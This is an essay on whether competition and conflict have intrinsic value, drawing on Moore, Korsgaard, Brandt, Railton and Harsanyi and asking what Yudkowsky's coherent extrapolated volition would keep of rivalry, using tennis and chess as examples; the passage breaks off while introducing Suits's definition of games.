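# Do competition and conflict have value in themselves, and would an idealised account of human values keep them?

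## What it means for competition or conflict to be valuable in itself

People compete in games and for jobs, rank and public office, and they take sides in struggles from which nobody gains on balance. One can defend these activities by their results, since rivalry makes athletes train harder and firms cut prices. One can also think that some of them are worth having apart from their results, as many people think of music and dance. Philosophers call the value a thing has for its own sake intrinsic value. Whether competition and conflict have it matters in practice to anyone who wants to work out what people would want with full information and time to reflect. That procedure is called idealisation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of it, coherent extrapolated volition, as a guide for an AI.

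Two friends play tennis on a Saturday, with no prize and nobody watching. They play as hard as they can for two hours, and both the winner and the loser go home a little fitter, a little better at tennis and in a good mood. Suppose they could have got the fitness from a pill, the improvement from coaching and the good mood from an equally pleasant afternoon doing something else. Would they have lost anything by skipping the match? Someone who answers no thinks the match was good only for what it produced. Anyone who disagrees has to say what would have been lost, which is hard because the match combined company, effort and the attempt to beat someone.

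### Competition, conflict and zero-sum

Competition here means an activity in which people seek something that not all of them can have, usually under shared rules. Holders of lottery tickets are not competing in this sense, because they only hope for the prize and nothing they do affects who gets it. Conflict means opposition in which each side tries to defeat or obstruct the other, with or without shared rules. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Two scholars who apply for the same grant are competing, but they are not in conflict if neither does anything to get in the other's way. A feud between families is a conflict, even if there is nothing left that both families want. The tennis match is both, since only one player can win and nearly every shot is meant to make the other's next shot harder. Competition and conflict can also involve cooperation. To have a match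 at all, the friends have to agree on a time, call the lines honestly and keep a common score.

A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Victory in the match is zero-sum, but the match as a whole can leave both players better off if playing is worth something whatever the score. Suppose that victory is worth 1 to the winner, defeat is worth −1 to the loser, and taking part is worth 3 to each of them compared with staying at home. The winner then gets 4 and the loser gets 2. More generally, if victory is worth *w*, defeat is worth −*w* and taking part is worth *t*, the winner gets *t* + *w* and the loser gets *t* − *w*, so both do better than at home whenever *t* is greater than *w*. A player who wins with probability *p* can expect *t* + (2*p* − 1)*w*, which is just *t* for evenly matched friends. Someone who expects to lose nine times in ten needs *t* to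 be more than 0.8*w* for the match to be worth entering.

The arithmetic treats *t* and *w* as independent, but they probably aren't. If neither friend cared who won, *w* would drop to zero, but much of *t* might be lost too, because a match that nobody is trying to win is usually dull. So it may be impossible to remove the zero-sum part and keep the rest. A positive total also isn't evidence of intrinsic value, since *t* might consist entirely of exercise and fun.

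### Intrinsic and instrumental value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the distinction by asking why it is good to help people in need. Perhaps it is good because their needs get met, and perhaps that is good because it pleases them. This chain of explanations has to end at something that is good for its own sake and that explains the goodness of everything earlier in the chain. That thing has intrinsic value. Things earlier in the chain have instrumental value in so far as they are good because of what they bring about. A thing can have both kinds of value, so showing that tennis keeps people fit is not an argument against its being good in itself.

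The same entry reproduces one of the longest lists of intrinsic goods that anyone has proposed, by the moral philosopher William Frankena. It includes cooperation, peace, security and harmony, but not competition or conflict. It also includes power, experiences of achievement, adventure, honour and esteem, and people get much of each from contests. One could read this as showing that contests are merely a convenient source of other goods, or equally suspect that some of the goods on the list themselves involve struggle.

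Being good for someone is also different from making the world better. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, gives the example of malicious pleasure, where a person may be better off for enjoying another's pain while the world is worse for containing that enjoyment. If the loser of a match says he would not have missed it for anything, that is evidence that it was good for him. A person could accept that it was good for him without accepting that the world is better for containing such matches, or the reverse.

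In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983), Korsgaard argued that the usual contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value conflates two distinctions. One is whether people value a thing for its own sake (a final good) or as a means to something else (an instrumental good). The other is whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself (intrinsic) or from some other source (extrinsic). Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which may be good for its own sake, but because of its role in people's lives rather than anything in the metal. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen put it in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), some final values are not intrinsic.

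Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepted most of this but found a gap in it. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects, so Langton treated instrumental value as one kind of extrinsic value among others. She added that a thing can have instrumental value when nobody values it, as penicillin did for millennia.

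Ridge (2021), in *Games and the Good Life*, draws a slightly different lesson from the ring example, that one might value the ring in itself even though an exact replica without the history would not have the same value. Contests seem to work the same way. The hundredth match between two old rivals may have value that a stroke-for-stroke copy between strangers would lack. Philosophers who follow W. D. Ross would reply that what has value is the fact that these two people with this history were playing each other, rather than the sequence of strokes. The history is then part of what has value, and the puzzle mostly disappears.

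What follows does not depend on which side of that argument is right. "Intrinsic value" here means the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. Korsgaard calls this final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "intrinsic value" in the same way out of respect for tradition, and notes that this usage does not imply any view on whether such value depends only on a thing's internal properties.

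### Isolation and substitution

G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) is the source of much of the modern debate, used a single method to find out what is intrinsically good. As Zimmerman quotes it, the method is to consider which things are such that, if they existed "in absolute isolation, we should yet judge their existence to be good". To apply it to the tennis match, we can imagine a universe that contains only the match, with no later gains in fitness and no memory of who won. If it still seems better for the match to exist than not, the match has intrinsic value.

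Nobody can follow the isolation test's instruction literally because, as Noah Lemos objected and Zimmerman agrees, nothing can exist entirely alone. For example, the state of two people playing at a certain time requires the people, the activity and the time. In their usable version of the test, we leave the match where it is and contemplate it as such, keeping its context and consequences out of mind.

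In the substitution test, by contrast, we keep everything the contest yields, both experiences and products, but remove the real opponent. We then ask whether anything is missing. The test is modelled on Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experiences they like while they do none of the things they seem to be doing. If plugging in looks like a mistake, something besides experience matters.

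Moore (1903) used a very similar case in *The Ideal*, some seventy years before Nozick. He imagined a person who enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company for all eternity, none of it real. He judged a universe containing only this person to be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and the company exist. Part of the difference is that real companions are good in their own right, but Moore thought that part of it was that the person's belief is false. He made the illusion complete and permanent so that no one could attribute the verdict to the usefulness of true beliefs or the pain of later disappointment.

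Moore also thought that contemplating a beautiful object is best when we correctly believe it exists, worst when we falsely believe it does, and in between when we only imagine it. Applied to tennis, this ranks playing a real opponent first, playing an opponent we know is simulated second, and being fooled by a perfect simulation last. Much of what repels people about the experience machine may be the deception, so the fair comparison for contests is between playing a real opponent and playing one we know is simulated.

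Even that comparison removes too much, because the player loses his friend's company as well as his opponent. A better comparison has the two friends spend the afternoon climbing a steep hill together, with the same effort, pleasure and gain in fitness as the game gave them. If nothing is missing, they valued real effort in good company, and the opposition was incidental. If something is still missing, the opposition is a strong candidate.

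Both tests end in a judgement that people can dispute. Moore said the same of his own case, where the decision rests with reflective judgement once the question is clear. The tests can still stop someone from counting the fitness or the friend as evidence that the fight is valuable in itself.

### Wholes that are worth more than their parts

The isolation test has a further difficulty with contests, which follows from a principle Moore himself defended. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, argued that we must not assume the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole organic when its value differs from that sum. He thought that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, although the object has little or none when no one is aware of it, and that mere consciousness, which is present in all awareness, does not make up the difference. Heathwood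 (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives a more everyday example. A life consists of its days, but it does not follow that its value is the sum of theirs.

Zimmerman illustrates the value of malicious pleasure with made-up numbers. John's being pleased at Mary's pain has a value of −10 overall. The bare fact that he is pleased counts for +5 and every other part for 0, so the remaining −15 must come from the combination of the parts. In a contest, the combination could add value instead. A match includes strain, frustration, a wish to defeat one's friend, the friend's determination to spoil every shot and, for one of them, a loss. If these total −5 when valued separately and the match is worth +10, the combination adds 15.

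Moore was certain that a good thing combined with an indifferent one can be worth far more than the good thing alone. He thought it only possible that adding something bad can improve a good whole, or that bad things together can make a good one. His view therefore gives a defender of tennis more support if opposition is neutral than if it is bad. Frustration and losing seem bad, at least to the person who experiences them, so the case for contests may need a combination Moore was less sure of.

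If contests are organic wholes, the value of a part considered in isolation doesn't settle the value of the whole, or the reverse. The wish to defeat a friend seems pointless or a bit nasty when considered alone, but the match may still be good, and a good match doesn't show that the wish is good. How serious this problem is depends on what happens to a part's value when it enters a whole. Hurka (1998) distinguishes two answers in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*. On Moore's view, the part keeps its value and the whole adds something extra, so the wish to win is worth no more on the court than anywhere else. On the view Korsgaard has defended, the part's own value can change, so the wish could be good on the court and bad at a sickbed. Isolation would then give the wrong answer even about the wish, because it removes the conditions that made it good.

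Not everyone accepts that there are organic wholes. Zimmerman doubts that malicious pleasure is one, roughly because a state like "John's being pleased" is too thinly described to evaluate. Lemos defends Moore's view against this and other objections in *A Defense of Organic Unities*. The dispute matters less for contests than one might expect, because "wanting to beat someone" is as thin a description as "being pleased", so on Zimmerman's approach too it would be unwise to judge the wish apart from its setting.

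### Three claims about conflict

Defenders of struggle tend to move between three claims without noticing:

- Conflict is good as such.
- Some activities that contain conflict are good as such.
- Conflict is a necessary part of some other good.

The boldest claim is that conflict is good as such. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* Moore observes that a judgement of intrinsic value, if true of one instance of a thing, is true of all of them, whereas a means may work in one place and fail in another. So if conflict is good as such, it is good even in a blood feud. A defender can grant that the feud is a disaster overall, but must still hold that something good remains once the deaths and grief are set aside, and it is hard to see what. Korsgaard's view of parts and wholes allows the weaker claim that conflict is good under certain conditions. The defender must then say what those conditions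 are, and most of the value may turn out to lie in them.

Someone who thinks that certain activities involving conflict are good in themselves can value a tennis match between friends without valuing a feud. This position is much easier to hold, but it attributes much less value to conflict. Ridge names play and achievement as the two most striking candidates for what is good about games apart from their usefulness, and points out that both also occur outside games. A child rolling down a hill, for example, is playing without an opponent. If the tennis match is good because it is play, the opposition may be irrelevant to its value or even detract from it, and the friends might get just as much value from play that involves no opponent.

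The claim that conflict is a necessary part of some other good depends on Moore's distinction between parts and means. A good may require both, but a means is necessary only because of the laws of nature. Under different laws, the thing that has the value could exist in full without it. A part belongs to the thing that has the value, which would not be the same thing without it. Training, for example, is a means to fitness, and a pill that produced the same fitness would do as well. But when someone beats a strong player who was trying to win, the opponent's resistance is part of the achievement rather than a means to it, so no pill could replace it.

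Moore added that a necessary part may have no more intrinsic value than a means has. A valuable whole doesn't make each part valuable, just as two stones being two together doesn't make each stone two. So a person can believe that opposition is worthless in itself, that it is often harmful, and that some good things cannot exist without it. Anyone deciding what to keep of human life could replace an ordinary means with a better one at no loss, as the pill replaces the training. But a necessary part has no substitute, so they would have to either keep the opposition, along with whatever harm it does to the people who lose, or give up the good it belongs to.

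## How an idealised account of human values decides what to keep

No list of intrinsic goods will settle whether to keep the opposition that some goods contain. Frankena's list does not include competition, but Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference article on what a superintelligent AI should aim at, cites that list as certainly incomplete. According to the article, the only way to complete it is to analyse human minds. Idealisation does this by starting from what people actually want, including ugly wants, and working out which of those wants would remain if people knew more and had longer to think.

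One of the two tennis players wants to win on Saturday, to rank above a certain clubmate, and to get even with a third player who, he believes, called a good ball out last month. We first write these wants down without judging them. Then we add information. A recording shows that the ball was out, and he no longer wants to get even, because that wish depended on believing the other man had cheated. Next we correct his reasoning. He cares about rank only as a sign of skill, but he has been collecting ranking points by entering tournaments full of weak players. Once he notices that these points don't show skill, he stops wanting them. Finally we give him time to reflect on whether he likes being someone who sulks for a day after losing, and he may decide that he would rather mind less.

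If he still wants to win on Saturday after the procedure, his wish probably doesn't rest on a mistake he could find, but the procedure hasn't shown that the wish is a good one to have.

### A single person with better information

Richard Brandt developed a theory of this kind in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the moments when they could affect the desire. Merely accepting a fact often doesn't change what a person wants. A boxer may know the figures on brain injury and still want to fight, and Brandt's test is whether he would want to after repeatedly picturing the injuries when he was about to sign for a bout. Brandt excluded praise, blame and reward from the process so that only facts and logic could change the desire. He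 expected some desires to fade, including cravings exaggerated by early deprivation. For example, a woman who needs to win because her father noticed her only when she won might lose that need.

Peter Railton uses the informed person differently in *Moral Realism* (1986). He asks what a fully informed version of someone would want their less informed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His fully informed self, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even though Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty and needn't want any himself.

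That difference matters for contests because someone with literally full information about Saturday's match would know the score in advance, and would probably have no interest in playing. Hardly any desire to compete would survive in a person who knew everything. Brandt avoids this result by limiting the information to what science and public evidence make available, which doesn't include the score. Railton can let the adviser know the score, because the adviser may still think that the man who doesn't know it should play.

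Neither theory has a rule against nasty desires. If a person knows the facts, has pictured them vividly and still enjoys humiliating people, the enjoyment passes Brandt's test. Philosophers also disagree about which facts should affect a person's desires, for instance whether a taste for rivalry should weaken in someone who learns that it evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

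In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed idealising the wishes of all humanity and having a superintelligent AI act on the result. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition".

Yudkowsky describes humanity's volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The first two conditions resemble Brandt's and Railton's conditions about information and reasoning. The third goes further. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky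 therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, based on Fred's own ideal rather than a rule against murder. A tennis player who is proud of his will to win has no such ideal that conflicts with it.

Yudkowsky considered extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred, and rejected the idea. Deciding that compassion is the good one is itself a human judgement, and he wanted the procedure to find that judgement in people instead of relying on a programmer's guess. He included the condition about growing up together because people change one another, and he thought it wrong to extrapolate someone who had made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. Rivals are presumably among the people who change us. Yudkowsky allowed that people might not want every social influence included, and gave the most appealing trash-talk television show as an example of one to leave out.

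He used three terms for the ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If it is a toss-up whether a person would care about rank after fifty more years of life, the extrapolation has spread on that point.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A player who resents every defeat and is bored by every victory has muddled wishes about winning.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would agree after long education and argument, as Fred would about Steve, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

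Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated wishes agree, with little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly opposes them. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create. In his example, our distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. An AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that account, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

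The same reasoning would protect contests in two ways. If our future selves prized rivalry for reasons that nobody today could understand, the AI would not push people into tournaments, though it might stop someone from abolishing them. A wish to forbid something also needs less agreement behind it the fewer futures it rules out. Forbidding all rivalry would take a great deal of agreement because it rules out most of the futures that anyone has imagined, whereas forbidding duels to the death rules out few.

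But later in the same essay Yudkowsky stopped treating this rule as part of the core proposal, because he worried that it would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He reclassified it as an optional rule for a pleasant society, to be adopted or dropped according to humanity's extrapolated wishes, so a defender of contests can't rely on it. He also discouraged predictions about what the procedure would produce.

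Arbital does make one such prediction, about conflict. If the ancient Greeks had given a superintelligence their values directly, they would have told it to aim at glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead used CEV and looked at the outcome before running it, they would have been horrified to find so few glorious deaths. Arbital uses the story to show why builders shouldn't trust their present values, and doesn't argue that this particular value would disappear. Knowing more about what battle deaths are like and what wars achieve might well weaken the desire for glorious deaths. It is much less clear whether the same knowledge would affect the admiration for courage and fame behind that desire.

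### Leaving spite out of the count

Some theorists exclude certain desires, however well informed the people who have them. John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, did so in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He first replaced people's stated preferences with their "true" ones, meaning those they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. Then he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even where these were among a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't require us to help him hurt another. Harsanyi still counted the malicious person as a member of the moral community, but gave his hostile preferences no weight.

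Robert Goodin named this practice in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). Laundering leaves hostile preferences out of the count, whereas a constitution can protect people at a later stage by forbidding certain results, such as the persecution of a minority, whatever voters want. Goodin argued that laundering need not be disrespectful, since people have preferences about their own preferences and often wouldn't want their worst ones to count.

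Laundering preferences would not necessarily remove a tennis player's wish to beat his friend. He can't win unless his friend loses, and accepting that isn't malice. If he would be just as pleased to see his friend take the defeat cheerfully, his friend's unhappiness is no part of what he wants. If a cheerful loser would disappoint him, he wants the unhappiness too, and Harsanyi would exclude that part of the wish. The desire for rank is harder to sort. A player who wants to stand above his clubmate might be equally satisfied by improving his own game or by the clubmate injuring his knee. Harsanyi would probably call the second satisfaction envy or malice, but the player may experience both as a single desire.

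Launderers have a practical reason to worry about people who want others to suffer, which Yudkowsky explained in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. One proposal for combining people's values is to let them bargain, with a randomly chosen person becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if the other 99% would all create heaven, a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them, slightly less than nothing. The 1% can then demand nearly everything in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to bargain from such a starting point.

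Arbital also describes a fallback in case the AI's builders would, on reflection, find humanity's combined wishes too horrible to carry out. The builders would rerun the procedure without the parts of people that would act with no concern for anyone else if given unchecked power. This is also laundering, but its standard differs from Harsanyi's because it disqualifies wishes that disregard others. It would keep a fierce competitor's wish for a willing opponent and honest line calls, but exclude a wish for a victim, even one held without malice.

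### Adding up a contest

Once we have decided which wishes count, we can ask whether a contest is worth having for the people in it. The earlier sum for the tennis match used a single figure for what taking part was worth on balance. Here it is better to separate the benefit from the cost. Let *p* be the value of taking part (no longer a probability), *w* the winner's gain from winning, *l* the loser's loss from losing, and *c* the cost to each player in effort, money and risk. The winner gets *p* + *w* − *c* and the loser gets *p* − *l* − *c*, so that

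total value = 2*p* + *w* − *l* − 2*c*.

If *w* equals *l*, the two cancel out and the total is 2(*p* − *c*). However much the players care about winning, the total is then positive only if the value of taking part, *p*, is greater than *c*. The table shows some cases in which *p* is 4 and *w* is 10.

| Case | Winner | Loser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *l* = 10, *c* = 3 | +11 | −9 | +2 |
| *l* = 10, *c* = 5 | +9 | −11 | −2 |
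| *l* = 12, *c* = 3 | +11 | −11 | 0 |
| As the first case, without 4 points of gloating | +7 | −9 | −2 |
| As the first case, without 4 points each of gloating and resentment | +7 | −5 | +2 |

In all of these cases, including those with a positive total, the loser ends up worse off than if he had not played. At a cost of 3, two evenly matched players could still both want to play, but a weaker player would need more than a 45% chance of winning to expect any benefit. If losing hurts just a fifth more than winning pleases, as in the third case, the total is no longer positive.

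Laundering can change a total from positive to negative. If 4 of the winner's 10 points come from gloating, removing them and leaving the loser's pain untouched turns a total of +2 into −2. But 4 of the loser's 10 points may be resentment at seeing the winner do well, which is also on Harsanyi's list. Removing both brings the total back to +2. So anyone who launders only the pleasures of a contest will tend to find contests bad because of what they chose to remove.

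When taking part in a fight has no value, fighting is pure waste, and the parties do better by dividing what they are fighting over. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values who compete for power may both expect more from a compromise than from fighting until one side takes everything. Two tennis players could also share the trophy without playing. They would save 2*c* in costs but lose 2*p* in the value of playing, so they would be worse off whenever *p* is greater than *c*.

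All of this assumes that we can measure a loser's wounded pride, a winner's delight and the price of a court on one scale. We may be able to rank such things without being able to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea of incommensurability to Greek mathematics. The Greeks could see that the diagonal of a square was longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they could not say exactly how much longer. If our knowledge of *w* and *l* is like that, subtracting one from the other is meaningless, and we can at most compare whole matches.

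The sum also treats the values as additive, which they can't be if contests are organic wholes in Moore's sense. Like the earlier sum, it leaves out the fact that *p* probably depends on how much the players care about winning. It also has no terms for spectators or for neighbours kept awake by the noise, although one could add them. The arithmetic is most useful for checking an argument about a particular contest, because whoever makes the argument has to say where the value comes from.

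### How rivals can agree

Two opponents can't both win, but both may want to play. An AI that acted only where people's wishes cohere would let them play, since they agree on that. It wouldn't choose the winner, because doing so would spoil the match they both wanted.

Arbital makes a similar point about people who disagree over values, using the example of two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would want an AI that assumed the other's figure or one in between, but both could accept an AI that worked out the answer by sound experimental reasoning. People who expect their idealised wishes to differ could agree on CEV in the same way. Rivals who accept a contest also accept a procedure without knowing its result, but for a different reason. The scientists expect experiment to reveal which of them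 was right, whereas before a tennis match there is usually no fact about who ought to win, and the players want play to decide it.

Agreement of this kind is easier before anyone knows the answer, as Arbital notes of the scientists. This is a problem for an idealised account, because the idealised players know more than the real ones. If the loser's adviser knows that Saturday's match will leave the player 9 points worse off, he will tell the player to stay at home, and there will be no match. Advice about a whole season would be different, because even with 3 points deducted for each match, a player who wins 50 matches out of 100 and loses the rest ends up 100 points better off. Idealised rivals can therefore agree to a practice of playing each other even where one of them would veto almost any given match. A player who loses all 100 ends up 900 points worse off, and his informed self has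 no reason to agree unless taking part is worth much more to him than 4 points a match.

The point extends to bigger disputes only where each side wants the struggle. One family may enjoy a feud that the other badly wants to end. They disagree about whether to fight as well as who should win, so they have no shared wish for an AI to act on. Agonist political theorists, who regard lasting conflict as a proper part of politics, would object to using agreement as the test for which conflicts to keep.

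### The activity, the desire and the opportunity

"Keeping competition" can mean that people go on competing, that they go on wanting to, or that they remain free to. These don't always go together. A tennis player who would like to mind losing less wants to keep the activity but weaken the desire. Someone else enjoys imagining revenge on a former employer and wouldn't want to lose the fantasy, but has no intention of acting on it. A third person has never boxed and never will, but thinks that people who want to box should be able to.

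Idealisation could give different answers about the desire to compete, the activity of competing and the opportunity to compete. Brandt's test applies to desires. Railton's adviser can recommend an activity, or recommend that a person start or stop wanting it. CEV could deal mainly with opportunities, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep options open when humanity's wishes are too unpredictable, and to wait for people to decide. He also preferred a small set of background rules to an AI that managed the details of people's lives. In Arbital's example, people coherently want not to be killed by an AI but have no coherent view about pizza toppings, so the AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

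Most ordinary contests would probably survive in the same way as the toppings. Chess could continue without idealised humanity endorsing it, as long as too few people wanted to stop it. This is a much weaker result than finding that chess is valuable in itself, since something could survive either because everyone on reflection valued it or because nobody could agree what to do about it.

Leaving the opportunity to compete open has two difficulties. The first is that one person's opportunity depends on other people still wanting to compete. If reflection removed the desire to play tennis from everyone except one man, he would still have the right to play, but he would have no opponent.

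Conflict may also draw in people who haven't agreed to it. If one person is free to start a feud, his neighbours are exposed to feuds. Yudkowsky once held something like the view that people should be forbidden to affect each other in any way without consent. He gave it up because he thought it would remove a great deal of human nature, including parts he judged worth having. It remains an open question how much unwanted conflict people would accept, on reflection, to live among others who can surprise and oppose them. He takes up a related problem in his later essays on Fun Theory, which are about what would make life worth living in a world without hardship.

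### Whether the informed self is a good judge

All these theories rely on a better-informed person's judgement, and several philosophers have doubted that such a person could judge well. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that comparing two lives requires knowing what each is like to live. If the informed self samples lives one after another and has already been a champion, he won't experience a contented club player's life as the club player does. If he forgets each life before trying the next, he has to recover all the memories later and weigh them together, and it isn't obvious that he could do this without his memory of one life affecting how he sees another.

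Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a person needs certain traits to appreciate some lives and the opposite traits to appreciate others. For example, someone who loves fighting will find a quiet life dull, and a gentle person will find fighting horrible. An adviser who could take up both points of view might have a character so unlike either person's that neither has reason to accept the advice.

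Sobel also worried that a perfected self might judge his actual life not worth living, much as some people think they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. In a comment on Arbital, a reader replies that if the improved self has only knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources, he would see that person as misinformed but able to improve, rather than hopeless. This reply addresses the worry about despair better than the worry about boredom, because someone who had learned to see every mistake in amateur tennis might find the game too feeble to bother with, even if a human being could learn everything he knew.

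Railton's account handles the boredom better, because his adviser is supposed to recommend what suits the person who will be playing. Another option is to replace the single omniscient judge with versions of the person who each know somewhat more than he does. Yudkowsky's discount for distance has a similar effect, because it gives positive advice less weight the less recognisable the adviser is to us. Neither change entirely removes Rosati's problem, because a person who has never liked competing may still need to change a lot before he can tell what he has been missing.

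David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges the reason for consulting an informed self. Normally we idealise to discover something that is true whether or not we idealise. For example, we use a working clock to learn the time because it tracks the time. But if what is good for a person simply depends on what he desires, his informed desires have no independent fact to track, and preferring them to his actual desires looks arbitrary.

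There is a good reply in simple cases. Fred wanted the diamond and only guessed that it was in box A, so correcting his guess serves a desire he already has. The reply is weaker when reflection changes what someone wants for its own sake. Suppose a boxer would lose interest in boxing after fifty years of thought. His present interest doesn't rest on a mistaken guess, as Fred's choice of box did. The best reason for following his later self is that he now wants his considered judgement to guide him. Yudkowsky builds this into his account by counting only the desires a person would want counted.

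Many people may not want that guidance. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, describes someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection he would no longer think his partner's interests deserved special weight, but he may buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people would dismiss such reflection as senseless, expect it not to change their views, or find their idealised self undesirably alien, like a boxer who says "that man isn't me".

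### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

Someone who trusts his reflective self may still find that he has more than one. Joe Carlsmith argued in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that what a person would value after reflection can depend on how the reflection goes, including which arguments he hears first, whom he talks to and what he becomes along the way. Suppose our tennis player spends ten years thinking, either in a monastery or in a training camp. He could learn the same facts in both places, but lose any wish to beat people in the monastery and come to want little else in the training camp. To say which man is his idealised self, we need a reason to prefer one path, and he may have no settled preference between them.

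This problem gets worse the further we extrapolate from present wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on Yudkowsky's proposal, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a modern computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, would eventually go blank. If a long education turned the first man into someone like the second, it would be odd to tell him that this was what he had wanted when he wanted to be chief. In a forum discussion headed *CEV*, a critic argues that further extrapolation makes it harder for people's wishes to cohere, and suggests finding what people agree on now and extrapolating only that. This would keep the result recognisable, but it would also build in whatever people agree on at the time, which for the Greeks might have included the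 value of battle.

Phil Goetz, another critic of CEV, disputed the assumption that reflection would correct ugly attitudes because they are mistakes. He argued that people who want to deny women full rights, persecute gay people or bully nerds value these things directly, so more information would not change their minds. He also denied that there is any principled line between human values and human errors, which would mean that nobody could preserve the values without the errors. If he is right, some people would still want to dominate others however long they reflected.

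Part of this is open to challenge, because some hostile attitudes rest on factual beliefs, for example about what a god commands, and would weaken if the beliefs did. Many people also resemble Fred in disowning the hatred they feel. Yudkowsky guessed that most of humanity wishes to be better, but he called his evidence for this worthless. He conceded that 80% of people might be selfish on reflection and vote for rules that let them torture newly created minds. He still refused to write a list of rights into the design, because he thought he would get some of them wrong, and suggested a human judge who could look at the outcome and stop it. He and Goetz agree that cruelty might survive idealisation, but disagree mainly about how likely this is and whether anyone should take the risk.

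Goetz also thought that wants such as being the alpha male or the homecoming queen differ fundamentally from wants that everyone can satisfy at once, and that they require eternal conflict. People whose wishes to win are incompatible may still all want to compete, which partly answers him. But this answer doesn't cover someone who wants only to be on top and would gladly skip the contest.

Forethought's essay argues that even well-meaning people's values would converge only to a limited extent. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may end once everyone has plenty of these goods and people turn to what they want for its own sake. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, which may be why their views are still close, and more reflection could move them far apart.

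Competition is a good candidate for this kind of breakdown. Once people could get its benefits by other means, they would have to decide whether they had ever wanted the rivalry itself, and they might well disagree.

The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them so strange that they either don't act on them or avoid learning them. If there are none, different people have little reason to end up with the same values. They would have to agree on what well-being is, how to trade one good against another and which experiences are best. The method of reflection also leaves choices open, such as how much weight to give first intuitions and how far to move from one's present wants. Forethought's standard is demanding because it requires people to agree closely enough to reach a future near the best possible. People could fall well short of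 that and still agree that chess should continue and blood feuds should not.

Where people don't converge, Forethought places more hope in trade between those with different values. One person might start recycling if another stops dropping litter, and on a larger scale people with different ideals could each shape their own part of the universe. People who love contests and people who love peace could agree to hold tournaments in some places and keep them out of others. Bargaining is much harder over goods whose worth depends on having more than somebody else. Forethought's example is a person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than his cosmic rival has. If the rival also wants to have more, no division of the galaxies can satisfy them both.

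## Chess and the value of difficult games

Two chess players each want to checkmate the other, and only one of them can. Anyone could arrange the pieces into a checkmate in a few seconds, but the players take turns, move each piece only as the rules allow, and may spend three hours trying to stop each other. When people compete for a job or in an election, the winner gets something worth having, which makes it hard to tell whether the struggle had any value apart from that. Chess between friends mostly avoids this problem, because the checkmate is of no use to anyone once the game is over.

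### What makes chess a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games share only family resemblances, so no definition could cover them all. But Bernard Suits proposed one in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue whose hero is Aesop's grasshopper, who played all summer. Suits defined playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of opposed papers by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka breaks Suits's full definition into three parts.

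A game has a goal that people can describe and reach without playing the game. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin for play. In golf it is getting a ball into a hole. In chess it is an arrangement of pieces in which one king is under attack and cannot escape.

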